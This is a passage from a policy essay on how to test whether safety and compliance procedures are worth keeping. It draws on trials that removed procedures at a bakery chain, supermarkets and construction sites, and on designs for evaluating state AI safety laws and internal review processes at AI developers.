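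Supporters of regulation also make mistakes. *Presume Much*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, cites reviews that checked forecasts of rules' benefits in 22 cases. The forecasts were too high by at least 25 percent in 10 cases, about right in six and too low in six.

A company's approval of a rule is also weak evidence of whether the rule strengthens or overloads it. When governments phased out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the response of DuPont, which made them, seemed enlightened. But DuPont also owned patents on several promising substitutes, so it may have expected to gain customers from the phase-out. A company may also praise a rule because it already does what the rule requires.

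Employees can support a procedure that they don't find useful themselves. The construction workers in *Should We Cut the Cards?* often thought the cards helped other people but not them. Experienced workers thought the cards helped beginners, although they themselves had learned from mentors. Workers also thought the cards would help with riskier tasks, such as working at heights, but people doing those tasks disagreed. *Should We Cut the Cards?* calls this the "Not for Me" effect. A survey at an AI developer should therefore ask when a procedure last changed what the respondent did, because everyone might say yes if asked whether the procedure is valuable.

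Specific complaints deserve more attention than general ones. One can check a claim that a named form takes four specialists two days a month, but not a claim that regulation stifles innovation. Companies' actions are also better evidence than their statements. If a developer keeps doing an assessment after the law stops requiring it, the assessment is probably useful to the company, though the public might still benefit from one that the company would drop.

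### Trials of removing rules

A direct way to find out what a procedure does is to stop it in some places and keep it in others. The bakery trial is the best example, although its checklists were mostly about sales and service. The chain had 145 stores and 22 checklists. Staff had complained about excessive control, and interviews identified two checklists that took a lot of time and seemed to do little good. Workers had to sign one every day to confirm that they had done things such as smile at customers. They used the other to record cash, computer problems and messages for the next shift.

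The company dropped both checklists in a randomly chosen half of its stores for six months. Sales in those stores rose by 2.7 percent compared with the rest, waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers rated the stores no worse. Fewer store managers left, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because those workers had found the structure helpful.

Before the trial, regional managers predicted whether the change would work in each store. Sales rose by 5 percent where they expected it to work and not at all elsewhere. A company's managers may therefore know which procedures are useless and where, even if their general complaints are unreliable.

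The extra sales were similar in busy and quiet hours, so they did not seem to come from the time staff saved. Surveys found more trust and commitment, and the researchers think some checklists do harm by making workers feel that the company doesn't respect them. Counting hours would not have revealed this harm. After the trial, the chain abolished the checklist about smiling but brought the other one back because it helped shifts coordinate.

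Friebel and colleagues summarise the choice in a formula. Removing a checklist is worth

c + θ − m × p × k

where c is the cost of the time it takes, θ is indirect harm such as resentment, p is the chance of a problem that staff would otherwise leave unsolved, m is the chance that the checklist catches it, and k is the damage the problem would do. In a bakery k is small, so even mild resentment can outweigh the benefit.

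For catastrophic risk, the possible damage is so large that whether a test is worth keeping depends on a tiny probability that nobody knows. Suppose an AI developer's test costs $60,000 in time and indirect harm, catches half of the problems it looks for, and guards against $1 billion in damage. If the chance of a problem is 1 in 10,000, the test prevents an expected loss of $50,000, and the company would save money by dropping it. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the test prevents an expected loss of $100,000 and is worth keeping. No trial could tell these two probabilities apart by waiting for accidents.

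One of two Australian trials of safety procedures took place at a construction project with about 80 workers. Managers strictly enforced the use of Take 5 safety cards, then made them optional, then banned them, then made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day when managers enforced them and about 10 when they were optional. The researchers watched how people worked in each phase and found no evidence that the cards improved planning or made anyone more careful. Many workers had filled them in before they reached the site. The trial covered only one project, was too short to test whether the cards teach workers anything over time, and could have missed very small effects.

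Oberg (2017), in *The Woolworths Project*, describes a year-long trial in 30 supermarkets. Ten kept the company's safety procedures, ten dropped every safety rule that the law did not require, and ten dropped the rules and also attended workshops on managing safety locally. Of the 20 stores that were free to choose, 19 stopped using the company's monthly safety checklists. Injuries that kept people off work fell significantly in the stores with workshops.

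Oberg reports no such fall for the stores that only dropped the rules, so the workshops may have mattered more than dropping the rules. Oberg acknowledges that staff might have reported fewer accidents, though the researchers saw no sign of this. Woolworths paid for Oberg's doctoral scholarship. The trial is fair evidence that a supermarket can drop many of its own safety rules for a year without an obvious increase in injuries, but weaker evidence that dropping them makes people safer.

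Medicine has far more experience of stopping established practices. *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* found 227 trials of ways to reduce low-value treatments and tests. But 85 percent measured the total volume of care, which can show that doctors cut back but not whether patients did just as well. A trial at an AI developer would have the same flaw if it measured only the hours saved.

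Governments have also tried suspending legal rules. From 2021 Denmark exempted seven municipalities from national and local rules in one area of welfare each. Two were exempted from the rules on childcare, two from those on schools and three from those on care for older people, according to *Midtvejsevaluering af velfærdsaftaler*, an interim evaluation by the Danish research centre VIVE. Nordic Labour Journal's *Municipal Denmark to unite freedom and control* reports that politicians, managers and staff used the freedom to rethink how they worked. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that services improved, and seven municipalities are too few for a firm conclusion.

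A milder approach is to keep a rule but review it after a fixed period. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, note that American law already requires agencies to review some rules periodically. But a 2024 government audit found that the independent financial regulators had carried out few such reviews. Officials have little to gain from learning that their own rule failed. There seems to be no trial of whether rules with a fixed review date work better than those without one.

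Illinois requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, according to Levi and colleagues. The review gives companies a regular chance to remove useless procedures, but nobody has to assess whether the law itself is working.

### Studies of AI developers

Researchers could compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws with developers just below it. Kay and Migueis cite a similar study in banking, of a rule that limited the fees large banks earned from card payments. The study compared large banks with exempt banks and found that the large banks recovered more than 90 percent of the lost income by charging depositors more.

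That comparison had many banks on each side of the threshold, whereas only two or three AI developers may be near $500 million at one time. Several duties also begin at the same threshold, so a difference between the companies would not show which duty caused it. A fast-growing company will probably also start preparing before it reaches the threshold, which makes companies just below it more like those just above.

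The Illinois audits offer a better opportunity. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) predicts that companies will have to show that their processes work as intended, so auditors should see more than the documents. A developer's first audit is due from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Researchers can therefore compare companies that qualify later with those already being audited. However, the largest developers will all start together, so there will be no similar unaudited company to compare them with.

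For those companies, researchers need measurements from before the audits begin, and 2027 is the last full year to collect them. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning data collection when a government adopts a rule, and Illinois has already adopted its rule. Auditors or the companies could still agree on a few simple measures, such as waiting times for safety reviews and the number of releases that a test result changed. New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, so almost no time remains to collect a baseline there.

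The Illinois law also requires developers to publish summaries in a machine-readable format and keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Researchers could use the summaries to check whether the text changes from one model to the next. A later official inquiry might be able to compare the unredacted information with the published summaries.

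A change in definitions could spoil such comparisons. If California adopted a broader definition of a critical incident, the number of reports would rise even if models were no more dangerous. Kay and Migueis suggest that companies report under both the old and new definitions for a limited time. This would add some work, but without it nobody could tell how much of a change in the number of reports was due to the new definition.

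New York's new office could learn more by choosing at random which quarterly risk summaries to question closely. Five developers would send it 20 summaries a year. The office could question half of them and see whether those companies' next summaries improved. Every developer would keep the same legal duties. The results would be harder to interpret, though, because summaries from one company resemble each other, and a company that faced close questions in March would probably be more careful in June whether or not the office chose it again.

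The small number of companies limits all of these designs. Suppose a state could audit three of six developers, chosen by lot, and each of the three then improved more than any of the other three. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. Even this result, the strongest possible, would be barely convincing, and a single exception would make it unconvincing.

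Trials within a single developer avoid much of this problem. The company could divide 20 teams into two groups of ten, give one group a shorter internal form, keep every safeguard and legal filing in both, and compare waiting times and review quality. There are 184,756 ways to divide the teams, so a consistent difference between the groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The company could also ask managers beforehand which teams would benefit, as the bakery did.

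To check whether the short form weakened safety, researchers could plant known faults in the material that staff review. If reviewers normally catch 80 percent of such faults, a trial would need about 80 planted faults in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 60 percent. A large developer could probably manage that over a year. But the result would apply only to the kinds of faults that researchers know how to plant, and reviewers might learn to recognise planted faults.

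A developer would also have to let outsiders see the result, even if it was embarrassing. Publicly registering the plan before the trial, as the bakery researchers did, would make it harder to hide a bad result or change the measure of success afterwards. One company's result might not apply to its rivals, but if several developers ran the same trial, their combined results would be much better evidence of what a mandate does.
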